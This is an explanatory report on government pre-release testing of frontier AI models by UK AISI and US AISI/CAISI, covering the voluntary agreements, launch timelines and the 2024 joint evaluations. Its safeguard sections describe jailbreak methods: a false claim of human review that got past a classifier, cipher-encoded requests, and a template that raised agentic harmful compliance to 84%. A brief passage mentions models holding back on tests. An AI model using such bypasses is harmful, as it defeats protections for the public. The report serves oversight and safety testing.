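# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and its effect on launch dates

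## What is pre-deployment access, and where does it fall before a launch?

Pre-deployment access is the access a developer gives an outside tester to an AI model before its public release. Since 2024, one British and one American government body have had this access, under voluntary agreements, to some of the most capable ("frontier") models, including models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their staff measure how much help a model could give with tasks such as hacking or building a biological weapon, and they try to break the developer's protections. The access window is the number of days between a tester's first working access and the model's release. The length of this window strongly affects how much a tester can learn, and whether the testing can delay the launch depends on where the window falls among the developer's other preparations.

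### The two institutes

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute on November 2, 2023, at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, presented it as a permanent home for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team set up four months earlier. The institute took the name AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, according to a note at the top of Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, an essay by its then director and its chief technology officer. The abbreviation UK AISI covers both names. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the science ministry that had housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

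The American body dates from the same week in 2023. The US Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency, to develop standards and test environments for AI models (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned this institute (US AISI) into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but the testing continued. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among CAISI's tasks. CAISI is much smaller than UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we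 need*, an article from the summer of 2026, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times that, with more than three times the staff.

Neither government set up its institute to license models. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists among the gaps in British law that there is still no statutory power to obtain a model or halt its deployment. UK AISI depends instead on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

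In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a new voluntary testing framework. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of models. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's advice. So even if an institute finds and reports a serious flaw, the company still decides whether to release the model, unless another part of government with other powers steps in.

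### From the end of training to general release

Building a frontier model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an immense number of examples. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so the developer improves it through post-training. This takes several rounds of further training on examples of good answers and on tasks that people or programs score. In some rounds, the model also learns to refuse certain requests. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way, and the company picks a near-final checkpoint as its candidate for release. The company may train the model further after that, in which case outside testers will have examined a model similar to the one customers get, but not identical to it.

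The company's own staff usually start testing before outsiders do. They measure what the candidate can do in dangerous fields and compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety policy to determine how strong the safeguards need to be. The layered safeguards include refusal training inside the model, classifiers (separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones), monitoring for suspicious use, and rules about who may open which kind of account. Testing by the institutes and private evaluators tends to overlap with this work. The company then describes the tests and safeguards in a system card, which it usually publishes on the day of release. Some models go first to a small group of chosen customers in a limited preview. General release is the date when ordinary customers can first use the model.

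The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes development stages that often overlap and repeat. A worrying result late in the process can lead the developer to do another round of post-training, after which some earlier tests no longer fully apply. Government testing can also happen at several points. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reports that both bodies had access at various stages of development and found weaknesses before and after deployment. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

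### What the testers can see

A tester who sends requests through an ordinary interface and reads the answers has black-box access. The tester cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the computations it performs to produce an answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this level of access as typical of current third-party evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ranks it as the shallowest of three levels.

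Black-box access varies with which safeguards and limits the developer leaves on. An institute needs to test both what the model could do for a determined attacker and whether the safeguards would stop that attacker. Safeguards obscure the first result, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may be able to provide a great deal of information about it or none at all. Developers therefore often supply a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and turn off the classifiers. NIST reports that companies frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Limits on the number of requests can also interfere, because testers may not get enough runs for a statistically sound result. To test the safeguards themselves, an institute needs a version as close as possible to the one customers will use.

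Testers also save time when they can see the model's chain of thought and the output of its classifiers. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and with it testers can more easily tell whether the model failed a task or held back. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to classifier scores, so they could use the scores to refine an attack instead of guessing why a request had failed. The company also supplied versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. Testers could build an attack against the unprotected model and then adapt it to the defences one layer at a time.

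Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model so that a test does not understate its abilities. Testers rewrite prompts, let the model try a task many times, or connect it to software tools. The effect can be large. In a 2024 test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI gave the model bioinformatics tools to use on biology research questions. The model had mostly scored well below human experts without the tools, but it did better with them and sometimes beat the experts, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Any score from such a test is a lower bound on the model's ability, since more elicitation might have raised it.

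A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks are simple. For example, government testers found they could get past an early Anthropic classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange. Others are more elaborate, such as putting a request into cipher or scattering its dangerous parts through harmless text. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request, so an attacker who has one does not need a new method for each question. Searching for one is also open-ended, because a failed search shows only that these testers did not find a jailbreak in the time they had.

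### When a test can move a date

In project planning, the critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the earliest possible finish. A delay to any task on it delays the finish by the same amount. A task off the path has slack, which is the amount of time it can slip without delaying the finish.

In a hypothetical 60-day timeline from choosing a near-final checkpoint to general release, internal tests take the first 20 days. The company spends the next 25 building and tuning safeguards, which come after the tests because the results determine what the safeguards have to stop. Final checks, the system card and sign-off take the last 15. During the same 60 days, a government institute wants 10 days for its own test, and the company wants the results 5 days before launch so that it can read them and decide what to do.

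If the institute only wants to know what the model can do, it can test an unprotected version from day 20 to day 30. Allowing five more days for the company to absorb the results, that leaves 25 days to spare. If the institute wants to attack the finished safeguards, it has to wait until they are ready on day 45. Ten days of testing and five for the company then run exactly to day 60, so the test is on the critical path even though it takes no longer than before.

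| Invented case | Government test | Earliest launch if the company waits |
|---|---|---|
| Test of abilities, no serious finding | Days 20 to 30 | Day 60 |
| Test of finished safeguards, no serious finding | Days 45 to 55 | Day 60 |
| Test of finished safeguards, five days late in starting | Days 50 to 60 | Day 65 |
| Test of finished safeguards, with a flaw that takes 10 days to repair and 3 to retest | Days 45 to 55 | Day 68 |

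Early access to unfinished safeguards eases the problem, and Anthropic gave the institutes prototypes to attack before the safeguards went live. If testers find a flaw on day 30 of the invented timeline, engineers still have 15 days of safeguard work ahead and may be able to include the repair. If they find it on day 55, none of that time is left. The size of the repair also depends on the kind of flaw. Anthropic patched the false-review trick, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the whole safeguard architecture.

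The condition "if the company waits" matters in the table because the company can instead launch on day 60 with the government test unfinished. It can also launch with a known flaw and repair it later, or leave out the feature that the flaw affects. A late start delays the launch only if no slack remains and someone with the power to hold the release, which neither institute has, decides to hold it. A bad finding delays the launch only if repair and retesting take longer than the days left and the person who signs off regards the flaw as a reason not to ship.

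### Four outcomes

In the simplest case, the test fits into the existing gap before launch. The company launches when it would have anyway, though the test may improve the product considerably, for example by leading to better safeguards.

The government's involvement sometimes delays general release, but this is hard to establish from outside. Companies seldom announce a launch date far ahead, so outsiders may not notice a delay of a week, and a delay they do notice may have several causes.

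A release can also become a limited preview, in which chosen customers get the model, perhaps on the original date, while everyone else waits. A company may choose this to let security firms prepare or because it is short of computing power, so a preview alone is not evidence of government pressure. A preview also gives the launch two dates, so anyone counting the days to launch has to specify which date they mean. The executive order of June 2026 provides for government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before general release.

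Lastly, the developer may withdraw the model after launch. Anthropic did so with Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after release, when the Commerce Department put export controls on it. That same month, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. A government can hold up a model without relying on its own testers. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the model went offline, but according to Transformer, its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, and it played only a peripheral part in the decisions on either model.

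## What do the agreements require of companies and governments?

Governments get access to models before release mostly through memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intent between two parties that courts do not normally enforce. The British government has published general memoranda with three developers. None of these documents sets a number of days for testing, requires notice before a launch, settles who may publish the results or lets the government's testing institute object to a release. The American government has published only summaries of its agreements, so it is unknown whether the full texts contain such terms.

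| Agreement | Companies | Models and stage | Text | Access length, notice, publication, right to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI | Next generation of models, before and after deployment | Public | None, apart from a plan for governments to share results |
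| US AISI memoranda, August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | "Major new models", before and after release | Summary only | Unknown |
| UK memorandum, February 2025 | Anthropic | AI systems in general, no stage named | Public | None |
| UK memorandum, July 2025 | OpenAI | Model capabilities and risks, no stage named | Public | None |
| UK memorandum, December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its frontier models, no stage named | Public | None |
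| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Models before and after public release | Summary only | Unknown |
| Renegotiated CAISI memoranda, reported May 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Models before and after public release | Summary only | Unknown |
| UK AISI partnership, May 2026 | Microsoft | Frontier models and their safeguards, no stage named | Summary only | Unknown |

### The Bletchley pledge

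On November 2, 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, ten governments, the European Union and ten AI companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) backed the idea of testing the next generation of models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records this, is an unsigned chair's statement, the host's summary of a meeting. The participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, but specifically for models "developed within their countries". That left Britain in a weak position, since most of the participating companies were American. The statement also preserved other governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but gave them no right to see a model first.

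The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, calling the outcome a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. In the statement itself, the companies accepted only that models should be tested and that governments should have a part in the testing. It left open how early a company should hand over a model and for how long.

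### Disputes over access in 2024

By February 2024, companies that had volunteered their models wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), which cites the Financial Times. The government replied that it would share findings "as appropriate" and would expect companies to act on any risks "ahead of launching", according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. That expectation, which officials gave to a newspaper, is about as close as the early British record comes to a rule on launch dates.

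On April 17, 2024, Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, asked in Parliament whether the institute had had access to the models that developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether developers had changed their models on request (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). Politico had reported that some developers had not let the institute test unreleased models.

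The following month, Clark's committee warned that the Politico story, if true, would undermine the institute's mission. The committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before deployment, the changes developers had made and any they had declined to make. It also asked ministers to name every developer that had refused access and to give the developer's reasons. The department responsible did not answer a reporter's question on the same point, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

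The UK's AI Security Institute gave a more positive account. In an update on tests it ran in April 2024, it described "real engagement" from the leading companies and mentioned one frontier model that its staff had tested before deployment. This is compatible with Politico's story, which concerned only some developers. At least one developer, Anthropic, cooperated early by letting the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

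The new Labour government did not give the committee its list. It replied in January 2025 that many of the details were commercially sensitive and that it could not publish them, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Another law firm, Wiggin, reported that the same reply said officials were still working to secure access agreements for testing before and after deployment, fourteen months after the Bletchley summit.

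### The American memoranda of August 2024

On August 29, 2024, US AISI announced separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that set up a framework for access to "major new models" before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The summary does not define "major". Developers often release updates to existing models, and outsiders cannot tell who decides whether an update is big enough to count.

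Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless described a broad promise of "pre-release testing of our future models" in a statement quoted by SC Media, and added that it was important for this to happen "at the national level". Jackson took this as a dig at SB 1047, a California bill that had just passed the state legislature and that, unlike the memoranda, carried penalties. If that reading is right, voluntary testing appealed partly as an alternative to state law.

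Neither memorandum's text seems to have been released under freedom of information law. The closest British attempt was a September 2025 request to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport for its agreements with Anthropic and a list of other companies. The department withheld everything on grounds of cost (DCMS, 2025), but it has never housed UK AISI, so its refusal does not show what the institute holds.

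### Britain's memoranda with developers

The British memoranda are public, but only a small part of them covers testing. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the earliest on February 13, 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from DSIT, the science ministry that then housed the institute, deals mainly with using AI in public services and the economy. One sentence commits the two sides to continue their research, through the institute, on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together on reducing those risks.

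The terms with OpenAI are looser. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) states that cooperation "may include" expanding the company's existing partnership with the institute, with a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind promised more in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), undertaking to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. That arrangement runs for 36 months, to about the end of 2028. The memorandum does not specify whom the institute has priority over, or whether access comes before release. All three documents are expressly voluntary and not legally binding.

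The published memoranda probably don't contain the working rules for testing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the institute and Google DeepMind had already tested models together before they announced a separate research memorandum in December 2025, and that memorandum covers other subjects, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought and studying AI's effect on the labour market. The three general memoranda also allow for separate binding agreements. If developers and the institute have written down how many days' access a tester gets, or who sees a draft of the results, those terms are most likely in unpublished documents.

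The government has declined to say which models the institute has received. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 for testing before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces his answer.

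Microsoft joined in May 2026. Its partnership with UK AISI covers methods for evaluating dangerous abilities and safeguards, along with research on how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* contains no promise of access to models before release.

### The CAISI agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluating models before public release, assessing them afterwards and conducting joint research. NIST also lists "voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' purposes, so any fixes are up to the company. The Trump administration had pledged in July 2025 to work with technology companies on vetting their models, and American officials had since become alarmed at the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according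 to a Reuters report in Geo News, *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

Testing in classified settings is the most notable term that the 2024 summary lacked. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. A classified setting presumably lets them compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks, which a company's own staff could not do. It also makes the results less likely to become public.

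CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with reduced safeguards, which shows that companies do give it access. The total is weaker evidence of what happens before launches, because it combines tests from before and after deployment and can include several evaluations of one model. NIST does not break the total down by company or date.

OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their 2024 terms to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson who called the two partnerships "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs". Neither the companies nor CAISI said which clauses had changed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted all five major American laboratories as covered,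 a group that does not include Meta, which took part at Bletchley.

The agreements also require little of the government. Nothing in the published summaries obliges CAISI to finish a test by a set date, though companies had wanted to know from the British in 2024 when tests would finish. CAISI also lacks a permanent basis in law, and draft bills to give it one had not passed when the agreements were announced, so a later administration could close it. NIST says the agreements were drafted for flexibility, which suits a fast-moving field but may also mean that they contain few firm numbers. They predate the executive order of June 2, 2026 and the commitments that Anthropic made on June 30.

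### Do voluntary terms affect launch dates?

A common complaint is that these voluntary agreements give governments no control over launch dates, and legally that is true of the published ones. None of them lets an institute go to court for access, and a company that handed over a model the day before releasing it would still have given access "prior to" release. The unpublished American memoranda may contain a notice period, but a company could break it without legal penalty if it is non-binding.

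In practice the complaint is somewhat overstated. A company that agrees to testing before release has to fit the test into its schedule, and the questions companies asked in February 2024 suggest they worried about how long it would take. Testing can also create more work for the company. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such changes can delay a launch when the schedule has no slack.

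But Narayan gave no example of a delay, and the answer is not very precise evidence. In it, Narayan put the number of models tested at "over 30", the same figure given six months earlier in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under these terms the company can still decide not to wait. The American government's export controls on Fable 5 were not based on the memoranda.

### What a company loses by refusing

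The most concrete loss is free expert help. NIST reports in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that by September 2025 both companies had described security improvements they had made because of work by CAISI and UK AISI. UK AISI credited the companies' willingness to share non-public tools and details of their safeguards, so a company that offers only shallow access would probably get less help. Some of this help is hard to buy elsewhere. Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only the institutes and the agencies around them have.

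Refusal can also damage a company's reputation if people find out about it. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release in September 2026, the Financial Times reported it and critics objected publicly. But the British government has a policy of not confirming which models it has received, which protects companies that refuse, and it has never met the 2024 committee's request to name them.

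The agreements carry almost no formal penalties. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, participation "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competing for government contracts. In the United States, CAISI is the industry's main point of contact with the government on testing, and a company outside the arrangement might find it harder to get its views heard there. Cooperation has done little to protect companies from other departments, though. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, while its partnership with CAISI continued.

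TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that UK AISI would lose the access its work depends on if OpenAI followed Anthropic in withholding models. An institute in that position has reason to be careful about asking a company to postpone a launch.

### The argument over binding duties

British politicians from both main parties have at times accepted that voluntary access would not be enough. In February 2024 the Conservative government judged that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems, according to Computer Weekly. Labour, then in opposition, promised a law. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported that Kyle wanted to compel companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government, and that he argued legislators had been "behind the curve"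 on social media.

In office, Labour planned a short bill that would have gone further by requiring companies to submit models to the institute itself, according to Tech Monitor. In January 2025 the government promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules and to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Ministers then put the bill off in favour of a later one that would also deal with copyright. On June 30, 2025 an MP asked whether the government would make testing before deployment mandatory. The minister, Feryal Clark, promised AI legislation but did not commit to that requirement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, contained no AI bill, according to Jones's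 *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026).

On October 12 the UK government announced a package of security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The package included some changes to legislation, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Within days ministers had tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

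In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that a British law would have limited effect because companies in the United States and China do most frontier development, and that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). His position may still be consistent with the October clause, which allows testing when ministers see a reason but does not require it for every model before release.

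Reynolds's worry is reasonable for a country that imports most of its frontier models, but it is hard to judge how serious it is. A developer avoiding a British test would have to give up its British customers, at least for a while. The worry is much weaker in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The obstacle there is political, since the June 2026 order expressly does not impose mandatory licensing.

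The argument for a legal duty is that voluntary cooperation is least dependable just before a commercially important launch, when a company has most to lose by waiting and a rival may not be waiting. Such a duty would bind both companies and could also make the terms public. In September 2026, groups from the American left and right asked the Trump administration to release the AI security framework it had kept private, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

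A duty to provide access would have little effect on launch dates by itself. If Parliament wrote the Bletchley wording into law, a company could comply by delivering its model the night before release. The law would also need to set a minimum access window so that testers had enough time, and give someone in government the authority to hold the model back after a bad result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists access to models and the power to stop them as separate gaps in British law, along with the lack of safety evidence before release and of independent checks on developers' claims.

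## What did the first joint tests, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, do in the time allowed?

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a long technical report on each. The reports describe in detail what the testers did in a short access window. Much less is public about UK AISI's earlier test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

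### The June 2024 test

Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it had "recently provided" the model to UK AISI. By then, the institute had finished its tests and shared the results with US AISI under a memorandum of understanding. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a technical document released at launch, specifies that UK AISI tested a near-final model. Neither document gives any of the institute's results.

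Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was understood to be only the second model that a developer had submitted to UK AISI since the institute opened. The first was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), UK AISI tested it before its launch, and two people familiar with the matter said the test found no significant new risks. UK AISI told Hersey that it would publish part of its Sonnet results at some point, but it does not seem to have issued a report on them.

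UK AISI may have had fairly limited access. In its own tests, Anthropic used internal research techniques to get answers the model would normally refuse to give, but it did not mention offering the institute the same help.

### How the institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their findings on November 19. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and interpretations as they went.

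US AISI and UK AISI write that they worked "during a limited period of access" before the release, but don't give the number of days. Staff first ran trials on a separate set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted the prompts and software, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and prepared a report.

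In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools instead of answering a single question. The testers' software sent the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of what had happened so far. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out in an isolated computer environment and included the output in the next message. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached the message limit. Depending on the task, the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, file editors and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

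The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, o1-preview. They had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, which lowers the risk of missing a jump in the new model's abilities but makes comparisons with OpenAI's models less fair. The scores are now of historical interest only. By mid-2026, the *o1* page in the research group Epoch AI's model database ranked o1 124th and the upgraded Sonnet 157th of 248 models. At its release, o1 had ranked first of 86.

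For hacking tasks, the institutes mainly reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, so one success in ten may be enough. The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 40 tasks and a success rate of about a third, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, or roughly three tasks, which is larger than many of the gaps between models.

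| Test of the upgraded Sonnet | Institute | Tasks and attempts | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | US AISI | 40 tasks, 10 attempts each | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | 29 tasks, 10 attempts each | 90% | 82% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | 14 tasks, 10 attempts each | 36% | 29% |
| MLAgentBench machine learning tasks | US AISI | 9 tasks, 5 attempts each | 57% ± 7 | 46% ± 5 |
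| Software engineering | UK AISI | Number of attempts varied | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | Number of attempts varied | 47% | 35% |

### Biology

US AISI used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. The five categories contained 1,166 questions, of which 600 were about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The rest covered laboratory protocols, complex cloning procedures, and the figures and tables in research papers. The benchmark's creators had already collected answers from PhD-level biologists, so US AISI could compare the model with experts without recruiting any itself.

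The human experts had used software for the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter with packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers (short pieces of DNA used to start copying a longer strand). The tools raised scores on the sequence questions, where the upgraded Sonnet slightly outscored the experts, but had no clear effect on cloning. Sonnet scored about the same as the experts on tables and well below them on cloning, protocols and figures.

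It is hard to judge from these scores how dangerous the model was. A model can sometimes pick the right option by eliminating wrong ones, and US AISI tested general research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. The institutes suggested that once a model matches experts on written questions, laboratory studies in which people attempt real procedures with AI help would be better evidence. UK AISI also assessed biology but withheld its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether those results were more worrying.

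### Hacking

Both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or solving another security puzzle. US AISI took 40 from Cybench, a public collection drawn from professional-level competitions, and allowed 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The upgraded Sonnet's average success rate over single attempts was 26.5%, with a standard error of 6.6 points, compared with 25.3% for the June Sonnet.

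None of the four models solved any challenge that took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Raising the message limit would probably not have helped the upgraded Sonnet much, since cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point.

UK AISI had 47 challenges of its own, 15 from a public competition and 32 written privately by internal and outside experts. Private tasks are useful because a model may have seen the solutions to public ones during training. The institute's reviewers rated each task by the skill it needed. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little security knowledge, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. The upgraded Sonnet led by one task at the apprentice level, solving five (36%) against four (29%).

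UK AISI staff also examined some failures by hand, giving the model hints or stepping in when it got stuck to find out how much human help it needed. In one difficult task, the model consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the crucial cryptographic one, even with extra hints. In another, it failed to write a working attack even after staff had supplied the right strategy and part of the code. For anyone worried about a person and a model working together, these results are more informative than a score alone because they show which steps the person would still have to do.

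Most of UK AISI's tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, and none was at the level of a government hacking team. The institute also used only one agent design. The model performed better after the institute fixed a problem with the Python tool and another with how it supplied a piece of information, so the institute thought further improvements might be possible.

### Software and AI development

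For its machine learning tests, US AISI used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent tries to improve a machine learning model. In one task the agent trains a program to identify marine wildlife in underwater photographs. US AISI left out the other four because they came with little or no working code, so the agent would have needed significant time for setup.

A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The agent had 60 messages per attempt, and each tool call could run for ten minutes. In theory one attempt could take ten hours, but most took less than four. US AISI found no statistically significant difference between the upgraded Sonnet and the June version, despite an 11-point gap in their averages. (The report's summary puts the older model's score at 48%, while its detailed results put it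 at 46%.)

UK AISI ran a set of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They ranged from web research that an expert could do in minutes to a programming problem that took about six hours. The upgraded Sonnet was clearly ahead of the comparison models on general reasoning and barely ahead on software engineering. On the machine learning tasks it succeeded 5% of the time, and the others never did.

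The signs of haste are clearest here. UK AISI attempted some tasks fewer times than intended, and it may have recorded some technical failures as failures by the model. Its staff did not read every transcript of the shorter tasks, so a correct solution with a small formatting error could have counted as wrong. The institute believed it had fixed most of the data problems but warned that the rest might bias its estimates.

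### Safeguards

The safeguard tests had the clearest results. UK AISI had used a publicly known strategy to develop a jailbreak against the June Sonnet, and it applied that jailbreak unchanged to the upgraded model. It tried the jailbreak on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and on its own set of requests for help with crimes, written in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Staff used a language model to judge whether each answer complied, and checked samples by hand.

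With this jailbreak, the upgraded Sonnet complied with 78% of the HarmBench requests on a single try, and with 98% at least once in five tries. The figures for the criminal requests were 72% and 85%. UK AISI also applied the jailbreak to difficult but harmless science questions, because jailbreaks sometimes make a model less capable and therefore less useful to an attacker. The model's accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%.

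The model was also vulnerable when it acted as an agent. UK AISI used AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks that require several tools, and added a simple template to each request. The model complied with 84% of requests with the template, up from 13% without it. The upgraded Sonnet was more vulnerable than its predecessor to one of two other public attacks and less vulnerable to the other.

US AISI applied four jailbreaks to HarmBench requests and had another model grade the answers from 1 (unhelpful) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. On 50 examples that staff had also scored by hand, the grader gave the same score in only 32 but was within one point in 47. Errors of that size would not change the conclusion that the jailbreaks worked.

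US AISI used a helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet for the grading, so Anthropic had given at least one institute a version that the public could not get. The institutes do not say whether they also used this version for the biology and hacking tests.

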